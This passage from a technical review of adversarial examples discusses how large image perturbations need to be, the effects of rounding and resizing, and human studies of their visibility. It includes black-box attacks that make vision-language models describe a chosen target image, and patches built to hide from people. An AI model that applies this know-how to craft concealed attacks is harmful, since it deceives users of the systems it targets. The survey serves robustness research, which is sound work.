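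Targeted attacks here needed 1.5 to 2 times the L2 norm of untargeted ones, less than the factor of two to three found on ordinary ImageNet networks. Most of the networks tested here were adversarially trained and had only 10 to 30 labels, and the ratios are close to those Pintor and colleagues found for robust CIFAR-10 models. The attack settings may also have affected the gap, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tuned the step size for the untargeted attack but fixed it at 0.01 for the targeted one. The results suggest that the extra perturbation a targeted attack needs can shrink as images get larger, but they don't include a figure for ImageNet.

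### What high-dimensional geometry can prove

Several papers use theorems to argue that large images must have adversarial examples whatever the classifier. The theorems rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in a space with many dimensions, nearly every point lies close to any region that fills at least half the space.

An image with n values between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube. Shafahi and colleagues considered a class whose label covers less than half of this cube. If we draw an image at random from the class, the chance that the classifier gets it wrong, or that a perturbation of L2 norm ε would make it do so, is at least

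1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give the bound in this form, which corrects a typo in the original theorem. U is 1 if the class is spread evenly over the cube, and larger if its images are concentrated in a small part of it. With U = 1 and ε = 2, the chance of escaping is less than three in ten million. The formula doesn't contain n, so a norm of 2 would be enough at any image size, even though opposite corners of the cube for 224×224 colour images are 388 apart.

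But images from a class with U = 1 look like television static. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so U is enormous. Enlarging images by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels raises U just enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions. To illustrate that content matters, Shafahi and colleagues compared 56×56 MNIST digits (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 pictures (3,072 values). Both datasets have ten classes, yet the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training.

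Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the argument to targeted attacks. They assume that every label covers at least a fixed share V₀ of the cube, however large the images become. At least half of the cube then lies within a distance ε₀ of the target label's region, where ε₀ is slightly more than √(ln(1/V₀)/π). The usual argument for regions that fill half the cube now applies, so nearly all of the cube lies within ε₀ + ε of the target label's region.

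The initial distance is short. If each of 1,000 labels covered a thousandth of the cube, ε₀ would be about 1.5. Let γ be the mean squared error allowed in the untargeted attack, so that ε = √(nγ). The targeted allowance is then about

γ · (1 + ε₀ / √(nγ))².

With γ = 0.0001, the targeted allowance is 5.5 times the untargeted one at 64×64 but only 1.5 times at 400×400, and the ratio approaches 1 as n grows. This depends on holding γ fixed, which lets the L2 norm ε grow with the side of the image. If ε were held fixed instead, the ratio would stay the same as images grew. The theorem also compares two upper bounds, so it doesn't show that the smallest targeted and untargeted perturbations become equal.

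The assumption about V₀ is open to doubt. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues defend it by noting that the average label covers 1/m of the cube when there are m labels, and by arguing that an accurate classifier must give each class a reasonable share. But accuracy on photographs constrains the classifier only in the tiny part of the cube that photographs occupy. A network could classify every seed correctly and still give almost all images of static the same label.

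Measurements by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also show that the bound is uninformative for real pictures. They drew a box around the images of each class and estimated its volume as e^(−λn). To have enough images, they generated at least 30,000 altered copies per class and kept the image sizes small. On VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32×32 to 2.91 at 96×96, so the volume shrank faster than exponentially with n. A class inside such a box has a U of at least e^(λn), and the bound then guarantees nothing until γ exceeds roughly λ/π. At 32×32, that is a root-mean-square change of about half the full range from black to white, while the attacks in the experiments succeeded with errors thousands of times smaller. The researchers acknowledge that the bound is below zero for real classes.

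The geometry therefore can't explain the measured trend. It doesn't show that robust classifiers exist either, because even when the images within each class are tightly packed, robustness is possible only if the classes are far enough apart.

### Rounding to whole steps

Saving an image rounds its values to whole steps, which matters more when the change per value is smaller. Carlini and Wagner's average untargeted norm of 0.32 amounts to 0.16 steps per value. Since the smallest change to a stored value is one step, a stored 299×299 image with this norm can differ from the original in at most about 6,660 of its 268,203 values, or 2.5%.

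If rounding at the end weakens the attack, Carlini and Wagner suggest repairing it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time. They say rounding rarely affects the fast gradient sign method at a limit of 0.1, or about 25 pixel-value steps, but does matter for their own attack because its perturbations are much smaller.

*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) observes that most papers treat an attack's output as real numbers, although an attacker wants to publish an image, for example on a website, and a published image has to consist of bytes. Some attacks convert their output by truncation, which drops the fractional part and can change the norm drastically. Suppose an attack makes tiny changes to every value of a 299×299 image, half of them upwards and half downwards. Truncation cancels the upward changes and turns each downward one into a full step,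 so a value lowered from 100 to 99.9 becomes 99. The perturbation then has an L2 norm of about 1.4 (with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1), however small it was before.

DDN rounds pixel values to the nearest step after every iteration, so its final image needs no further rounding. Boundary projection, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, also accounts for how rounding changes the perturbation's length. It first crosses into a wrong label's region, then moves along the boundary towards the original photograph, rescaling each of these moves so that the rounded result has the intended length. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues report smaller perturbations after 20 iterations than DDN produces after 100.

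*DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to decide which way to round. It rounds a fractional value up if increasing the value would raise the loss, and down if decreasing it would. Every rounding error then helps the attack, but the norm grows, because a change of a tenth of a step can become a full step.

Converting between formats can cause failures too. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) points out that a complete recognition system accepts whole numbers and scales them before passing them to its network. An attack on the network alone has to undo this scaling, and the resulting valid image may no longer fool the system, whether or not the attack was targeted. The paper proposes a black-box attack that works with whole numbers from the start. A simpler precaution under the L∞ norm is to use only limits that are a whole number of steps, as *Analysis of adversarial attacks against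 CNN-based image forgery detectors* (2018) does.

Rounding also affects comparisons between image sizes. Attacks on the undefended ResNet-50 for ResynthDB needed a root-mean-square change of 0.67 steps at 64×64 but only 0.06 at 400×400. A stored image within those norms could differ from the original in up to 45% of its values at the smaller size and 0.3% at the larger. The 400×400 figure therefore applies to unrounded pixel values, and an attacker who had to save the image might well need a larger norm. Rounding matters less for the adversarially trained ResNet-50s for VegSeed and Food-30, where attacks needed changes of about 1.7 and 1.9 steps at 400×400.

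The enlarged CIFAR-10 experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used an even smaller limit, 0.08% of the pixel range, or a fifth of a step. Rounding to the nearest step would undo all of these perturbations. The experiments are still valid evidence about how a network's sensitivity grows with the size of its input, but not about attacks on stored images.

### Camera-sized photographs

The largest images in these experiments were 400×400, while the original VegSeed photographs were 3,456×4,608, with about 48 million colour values. A program shrinks such a photograph before it reaches a network that takes 224×224 images. An attacker who can alter only the original file has to find changes that survive the shrinking, and the norm of those changes depends on how the program shrinks the image.

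Suppose the attacker needs a perturbation of norm 3 in the 224×224 image. If the resizing program averages all the original pixels that make up each new one, the attacker keeps the norm smallest by changing them all equally. The norm in the original photograph is then about 53, although the root-mean-square change is still 2 steps. But some programs compute each new pixel from only the four nearest original pixels. The attacker can then leave the other pixels unchanged, and a norm between 3 and 6 in the original photograph is enough.

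Averaging also lets the attacker shift the network's input by less than one step, even though the file stores only whole numbers. To shift one pixel of a 299×299 image by 0.16 steps, the attacker can change about 28 of the 178 original pixels behind it by one whole step each. The norm of this change is 2.5 times that of shifting all 178 pixels by 0.16 steps, which the file could not store. An L2 norm for a camera photograph is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states whether it applies to the file or to the network's input, and how the program converted one to the other.

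## Whether a smaller norm is harder for people to see

Making a pattern fainter makes it harder to see, but a different pattern with a smaller norm may be easier to see. In one experiment, some patterns needed an L2 norm nine times as large as others before observers noticed them. Many attacks on ordinary ImageNet networks also need so little change that people probably can't see it, in which case a smaller norm makes no visible difference.

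For years, few researchers tested with people whether a smaller norm is harder to see. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. About a fifth of those 27 assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, and half used norms because other papers did.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) ran an early test in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asking people to categorise altered versions of small pictures from MNIST and CIFAR-10. According to Sen and colleagues' summary, people could categorise two altered versions of a picture differently even when both were equally far from the original in L0, L2 or L∞ norm. The test covered only those three norms, and it measured whether people could still name the object rather than whether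 they could see the change. In a normal-sized photograph, people may notice a change long before it affects what they would call the object.

In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) used human judgments to guide an attack. In each round, their search generates up to 20 altered images, a person picks the ones closest to the original, and the search uses those choices to generate the next batch. About ten rounds were enough to find a misclassified image on three datasets of small images. Different people made similar choices, and these could differ from a ranking by L1 norm, so the mismatch between norms and perception is not just a matter of individual taste.

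### Raising a perturbation until it shows

Sen and colleagues measured just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes an observer can detect under given viewing conditions. They prepared ten patterns for each of three 299×299-pixel ImageNet photographs, which showed a panda, a macaw and a cat. Two patterns came from attacks on Inception v3, one using the one-step fast gradient sign method and the other using PGD aimed at a chosen label, such as "guacamole" for the cat. The other eight changed a selected set of colour values by equal amounts, raising dark values and lowering bright ones.

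Each trial began with the unaltered photograph. The observer pressed the right arrow key to strengthen the pattern and the left to weaken it, and submitted the image once the change was just noticeable. With the eight artificial patterns, observers who still saw nothing after 128 presses could give up.

The researchers recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. To check attention, they included four trials in which a photograph suddenly became very noisy at the twentieth press. They kept only the 42 people who stopped within two presses of that point in all four trials.

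On the macaw, the median threshold for the targeted attack pattern was an L2 norm of about 1,049 on the 0–255 scale (4.1 on the 0–1 scale). For the pattern that changed every colour value equally, which mostly reduces contrast, it was 4,402 (17.3). The table gives the median thresholds for this and other artificial patterns on the 0–1 scale. The 3-norm is the cube root of the sum of the cubed absolute changes.

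| Photograph | What the pattern changes | Steps per changed value | L2 norm | 3-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 96 scattered pixels, all three colours | 31 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Cat | 8×12-pixel rectangle, all three colours | 35 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Cat | 288 pixels around the eyes, red only | 37 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Panda | 288 scattered pixels, red only | 57.5 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Cat | 288 scattered pixels, red only | 62 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
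| Panda | 101×101-pixel square, all three colours | 6 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| Cat | 101×101-pixel square, all three colours | 12 | 8.2 | 1.5 |
| Macaw | Every colour value | 8.5 | 17.3 | 2.1 |
| Panda | Every colour value | 9.5 | 19.3 | 2.4 |

On the panda image, a typical observer would notice the scattered dots at an L2 norm of 3 but miss the loss of contrast at an L2 norm of 15, so the perturbation with the smaller norm would be easier to see.

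### A test that rules out every p-norm

L1, L2 and L∞ belong to a family of norms with the formula

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

A larger p gives more weight to the largest changes, and L∞ is the limit as p grows. Even if L1, L2 and L∞ all fail to match human vision, some other p, such as 2.7, might match it, so Sen and colleagues designed their artificial patterns to test every p at once.

If a pattern changes s colour values by the same amount a, its norm is

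‖δ‖ₚ = a · s^(1/p).

For any p, two patterns with the same s therefore have equal norms only if they have the same a. If some p-norm matched perception, observers would notice both patterns at the same a.

Patterns that changed the same number of values were not equally easy to see. On the cat, two patterns each changed the red value of 288 pixels. The median observer noticed the change at 62 steps when the pixels were scattered, but at 37 when they were around the eyes, where people tend to look. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶). On the panda, the median was 57.5 steps when the pattern changed 288 scattered red values, but 31 when it changed all three colours of 96 pixels, which is also 288 values.

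On the panda, the median observer noticed the 101×101 square at 6 steps and the change to the whole image only at 9.5. This contradicts another prediction, that under any finite p, a pattern that changes more values should become noticeable at a smaller change per value. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edges of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.

The one-step attack is another example. On the panda, its median L1 norm was 1,068,581 on the 0–255 scale, or about 4 steps per value, compared with 9.5 for the contrast pattern. Like the contrast pattern, it changes nearly every value by the same amount, so the two differ mainly in which values go up and which go down. P-norms ignore the signs of the changes, so none can measure this difference.

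One clear counterexample refutes the claim that a single p-norm matches perception on every image, so three photographs are enough for this argument. Establishing a visibility threshold for photographs in general would require many more.

### Why p = 3 came closest

An imperfect norm may still be a useful approximation. To compare measures, Sen and colleagues divided each threshold by the size of the original photograph under the same measure and calculated how much the results varied across observers and patterns. The results varied least for the 3-norm of the measures they tried.

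They don't explain why, but the medians suggest a reason. On the cat, the large square has 106 times as many changed values as the small rectangle. If the L2 norm matched perception, the noticeable change per value would fall by a factor of √106, or 10.3, from the rectangle to the square. Under the 3-norm it would fall by a factor of 4.7, and under L∞ it would stay the same. The measured factor was 2.9 on the cat, and 5.2 on the panda between the 96 scattered pixels and the square.

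People therefore seem to give large local changes more weight than the L2 norm does, but they also respond to how many values change, which L∞ ignores. In the table above, the largest L2 threshold is about nine times the smallest, while the largest 3-norm threshold is about three times the smallest. The exact value of 3 is less certain, since p = 4 would fit these medians about equally well. The study's method of comparing measures also favours any measure that makes perturbations look small relative to the photograph.

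SSIM also failed the study's tests, as did the earth mover's distance and the distance between the internal features that Inception v3 computes for the two images. The earth mover's distance compares how often each pixel value occurs in the two images, regardless of position. On the macaw, just-noticeable red dots changed the Inception v3 features by a median of 1.8, while the just-noticeable targeted attack changed them by 13.6. This gap is unsurprising, since the attack was designed to disturb that same network. The study did not test LPIPS.

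### Brief comparisons of two images

Laidlaw and colleagues tested visibility with many more images and less time to inspect them. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and another image for a second, then said whether the two images were the same or different. The researchers collected about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs. People called identical images different 4.1% of the time.

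The table shows how often people judged an altered image different from its original. The L2 limits were 2.4, 4.7 and 9.4 on the 0–1 scale, and the L∞ limits were 2, 4 and 8 steps. The last column gives the attack's success rate at the middle limit, against a network trained to resist that attack.

| Attack | Small limit | Middle limit | Large limit | Success at middle limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
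| L∞ | 7% | 11% | 39% | 44.3% |
| L2 | 8% | 12% | 51% | 59.0% |
| JPEG-based | 6% | 16% | 51% | 25.2% |
| Pixel-shifting | 8% | 17% | 37% | 34.7% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% | 30.8% |
| Perceptual PGD | 7% | 9% | 25% | 68.6% |
| Lagrangian Perceptual Attack | 14% | 27% | 45% | 98.4% |

For all seven attacks, a larger limit made the changes easier to notice. Doubling the L2 limit from 2.4 to 4.7 raised the share of pairs that people called different by only four percentage points, but doubling it again raised the share by 39 points. People also called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so they probably detected a real change in about 8% of pairs at the L2 limit of 4.7.

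Comparing different attacks by norm is less reliable. At 224×224, the usual input size for the ResNet-50 networks in this study, an L∞ limit of 8 steps permits an L2 norm of up to 12.2. People noticed the L∞ perturbations in 39% of pairs and the L2 perturbations, which had a limit of 9.4, in 51%. If the L∞ perturbations came close to their maximum L2 norm, they were larger than the L2 perturbations by that measure but still harder to see.

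LPIPS predicted visibility well, with a correlation of 0.94 between an attack's average LPIPS distance at a given limit and how often people noticed it. The correlation uses averages over groups of images, so LPIPS may be less accurate for a single photograph. Attacks with the same LPIPS limit could also differ in visibility. At a limit of 0.5, people noticed the Lagrangian attack in 27% of pairs and Perceptual PGD in 9%, perhaps because Perceptual PGD often stopped short of the limit.

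### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments involve fewer people but test newer attacks. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, study attacks on models that describe images in text. Their attack, M-Attack-V2, changes a picture so that the model describes a chosen target image instead.

Ten participants each saw 40 images, all of them altered, with ten from each of four attacks and an L∞ limit of 16/255. Participants were told that exactly half were altered and were asked to choose the 20 that looked most altered. The average L2 figures in the table are evidently root-mean-square changes, converted here to steps.

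| Attack | Root-mean-square change, in steps | Share of images picked |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 14.5 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 15.3 | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 11.2 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 9.2 | 30% |

Every participant had to pick half of the images, so these rates had to average 50%. They show which attacks looked worse than others, but not how often people would notice them in ordinary use. The L2 norm partly predicts the order, because people picked the two attacks with the smallest norms least often. But people picked SSA-CWA much less often than AnyAttack, even though its norm was slightly larger. M-Attack-V2's norm was about a fifth larger than M-Attack's, but people picked the two at almost the same rate.

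A second test measured detection more directly. Participants judged 50 images one at a time, half of them altered by M-Attack-V2, without seeing the originals. With a limit of 16/255, they identified 42% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255, they identified 27.4% and wrongly flagged 6.9%. Halving the limit made this attack harder to see, while its success rate on one of the models, Grok 4.7, fell only from 100% to 98%.

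Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, tested adversarial patches, which change only part of an image. Each patch covered an 84×84-pixel square of a 224×224 image. They showed 20 pairs of altered and clean images to 28 people with a background in machine learning. For each pair, participants could pick one image as altered, or say that both looked clean or both looked altered.

People correctly identified 94.5% of the patches made by an ordinary targeted PGD attack with an L∞ limit of 16/255, but only 4.2% of those made by IAP, which has no such limit. IAP searches for an area that affects the classifier's output but has enough texture to hide changes. It also changes a pixel's three colour channels together to avoid shifting its hue.

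This is good evidence that placement and colour matter, but it doesn't show that IAP's perturbations had larger norms. Dutta and Zhang report no L2 norms for the two sets of patches, and a perturbation with no limit on its size can still be small. On ResNet-50, SSIM within the patch averaged 0.94 for IAP and 0.79 for PGD, so IAP may have changed the image less.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studies the reverse of an ordinary attack: large changes that make a picture unrecognisable to people but leave the model's correct answer intact. Five participants categorised CIFAR-10 pictures altered this way and copies with random noise of equal L2 norm. At a norm of 5, which is about 23 steps per value on these small pictures, they recognised 63% of the pictures with structured changes and 50% of the noisy ones. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so this small test can't show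 whether the type of change mattered.

The difference was much clearer when a second neural network stood in for people. It recognised 80% of the structured images but only 20% of the noisy ones. People coped with the noise far better than that network did, which is a reason for caution when a study replaces human observers with a model.

### Attack norms compared with visibility thresholds

Carlini and Wagner's attack on Inception v3 used 299×299 images, the same size that Sen and colleagues showed to observers, so the L2 norms can be compared without rescaling. The attack's average norms ranged from 0.32 for the easiest labels to 2.22 for the least likely ones, all below the macaw threshold of 4.1 for a targeted attack.

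Each press of the key increased the norm of the attack patterns by about 0.5, so the weakest perturbation observers could select was already larger than the average untargeted one. Reducing an attack's norm from 0.96 to 0.8 might show that its optimiser is better, but probably wouldn't hide anything people could see before. The same is true of many differences described earlier between attacks on undefended ImageNet networks, such as the one between DDN and PerC-AL.

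The 2.22 figure calls for more caution because, although it is about half the macaw threshold, it is close to the lowest thresholds in the table, 2.1 for scattered pixels and 2.3 for a small rectangle. The macaw pattern came from PGD, which spreads small changes over the whole image. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack concentrates more of its change in fewer pixels, and some of those changes may be visible. The 2.22 figure is also an average, so some photographs needed larger changes.

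The threshold of 4.1 comes from one photograph and one pattern. It is a median, so about half of the observers noticed the pattern below that value. Observers could switch between the altered image and the original, which makes small differences easier to find than in a one-second comparison. A person who sees only the altered image would probably need a larger change to notice it. None of these online studies controlled screen brightness or viewing distance.

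Norms are also hard to compare when image sizes differ. For the same root-mean-square change, a norm of 4.1 at 299×299 corresponds to 3.1 at 224×224, very close to the L2 limit of 3 that Scionis and colleagues use for ImageNet. But Laidlaw and colleagues found that people judged only 12% of pairs different at a limit of 4.7, so 3.1 is not a sharp boundary between visible and invisible changes. Whether people notice a change also depends on how large each image appears on the screen.

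Reducing the norm can still make a perturbation harder to see if it starts well above these thresholds. In the label-only tests described earlier, HopSkipJump's average norm for a chosen label on ViT was still 14.2 after 10,000 queries. People would probably notice many perturbations of that size, so further reductions could help an attacker who needs to hide the change.

### Perturbations on adversarially trained models

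Attacks on adversarially trained networks need larger norms, closer to the range that people can see. The strongest attack ensemble from Scionis and colleagues failed on more than a quarter of photographs for one defended ImageNet network at an L2 limit of 3, even though any wrong label counted as a success. Requiring a specific wrong label raises the norm further, by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 on the robust CIFAR-10 networks that Pintor and colleagues tested.

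An increase of that size may be visible. When Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the L2 limit from 4.7 to 9.4, the share of altered images that people judged different rose from 12% to 51%. Their perturbations came from untargeted attacks on adversarially trained networks. On an undefended network, targeting a random label instead of the easiest one triples the norm, but the norm stays below every threshold in the table. Whether the target affects visibility therefore depends on how robust the model is. None of the experiments above tested this directly by showing people targeted perturbations made for a robust ImageNet network.

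Adversarial training changes the pattern of a perturbation as well as its size. On an ordinary network, a targeted perturbation usually looks like faint noise. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) found that large perturbations made against adversarially trained networks often add recognisable features of another class. This is probably because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore many faint patterns. The attacker then has to alter features the network still relies on, such as shapes and outlines, which people also rely on.

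This makes it harder to infer visibility from the norm. Someone comparing the two images may easily spot an added outline, while someone who sees only the altered image may take the outline for part of the scene. If the change is strong enough, people may agree with the model's new label. The image is then no longer an adversarial example in the usual sense, because the model's answer is arguably right.

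Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* that small-norm perturbations made with ordinary networks hardly affected which category people reported seeing. Perturbations in the same range of norms made with adversarially trained networks often changed people's answers and could steer them towards a chosen category. The norm therefore did not predict which perturbations would mislead people.

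Perturbations that people rarely notice can also have a small effect on their judgements. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people pairs of altered images and asked questions such as which one looked more like a cat. People chose the image that the attack had pushed towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 of the 255 steps. At the same L∞ limit, the smallest that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, people judged only 7% of altered images different from their originals.
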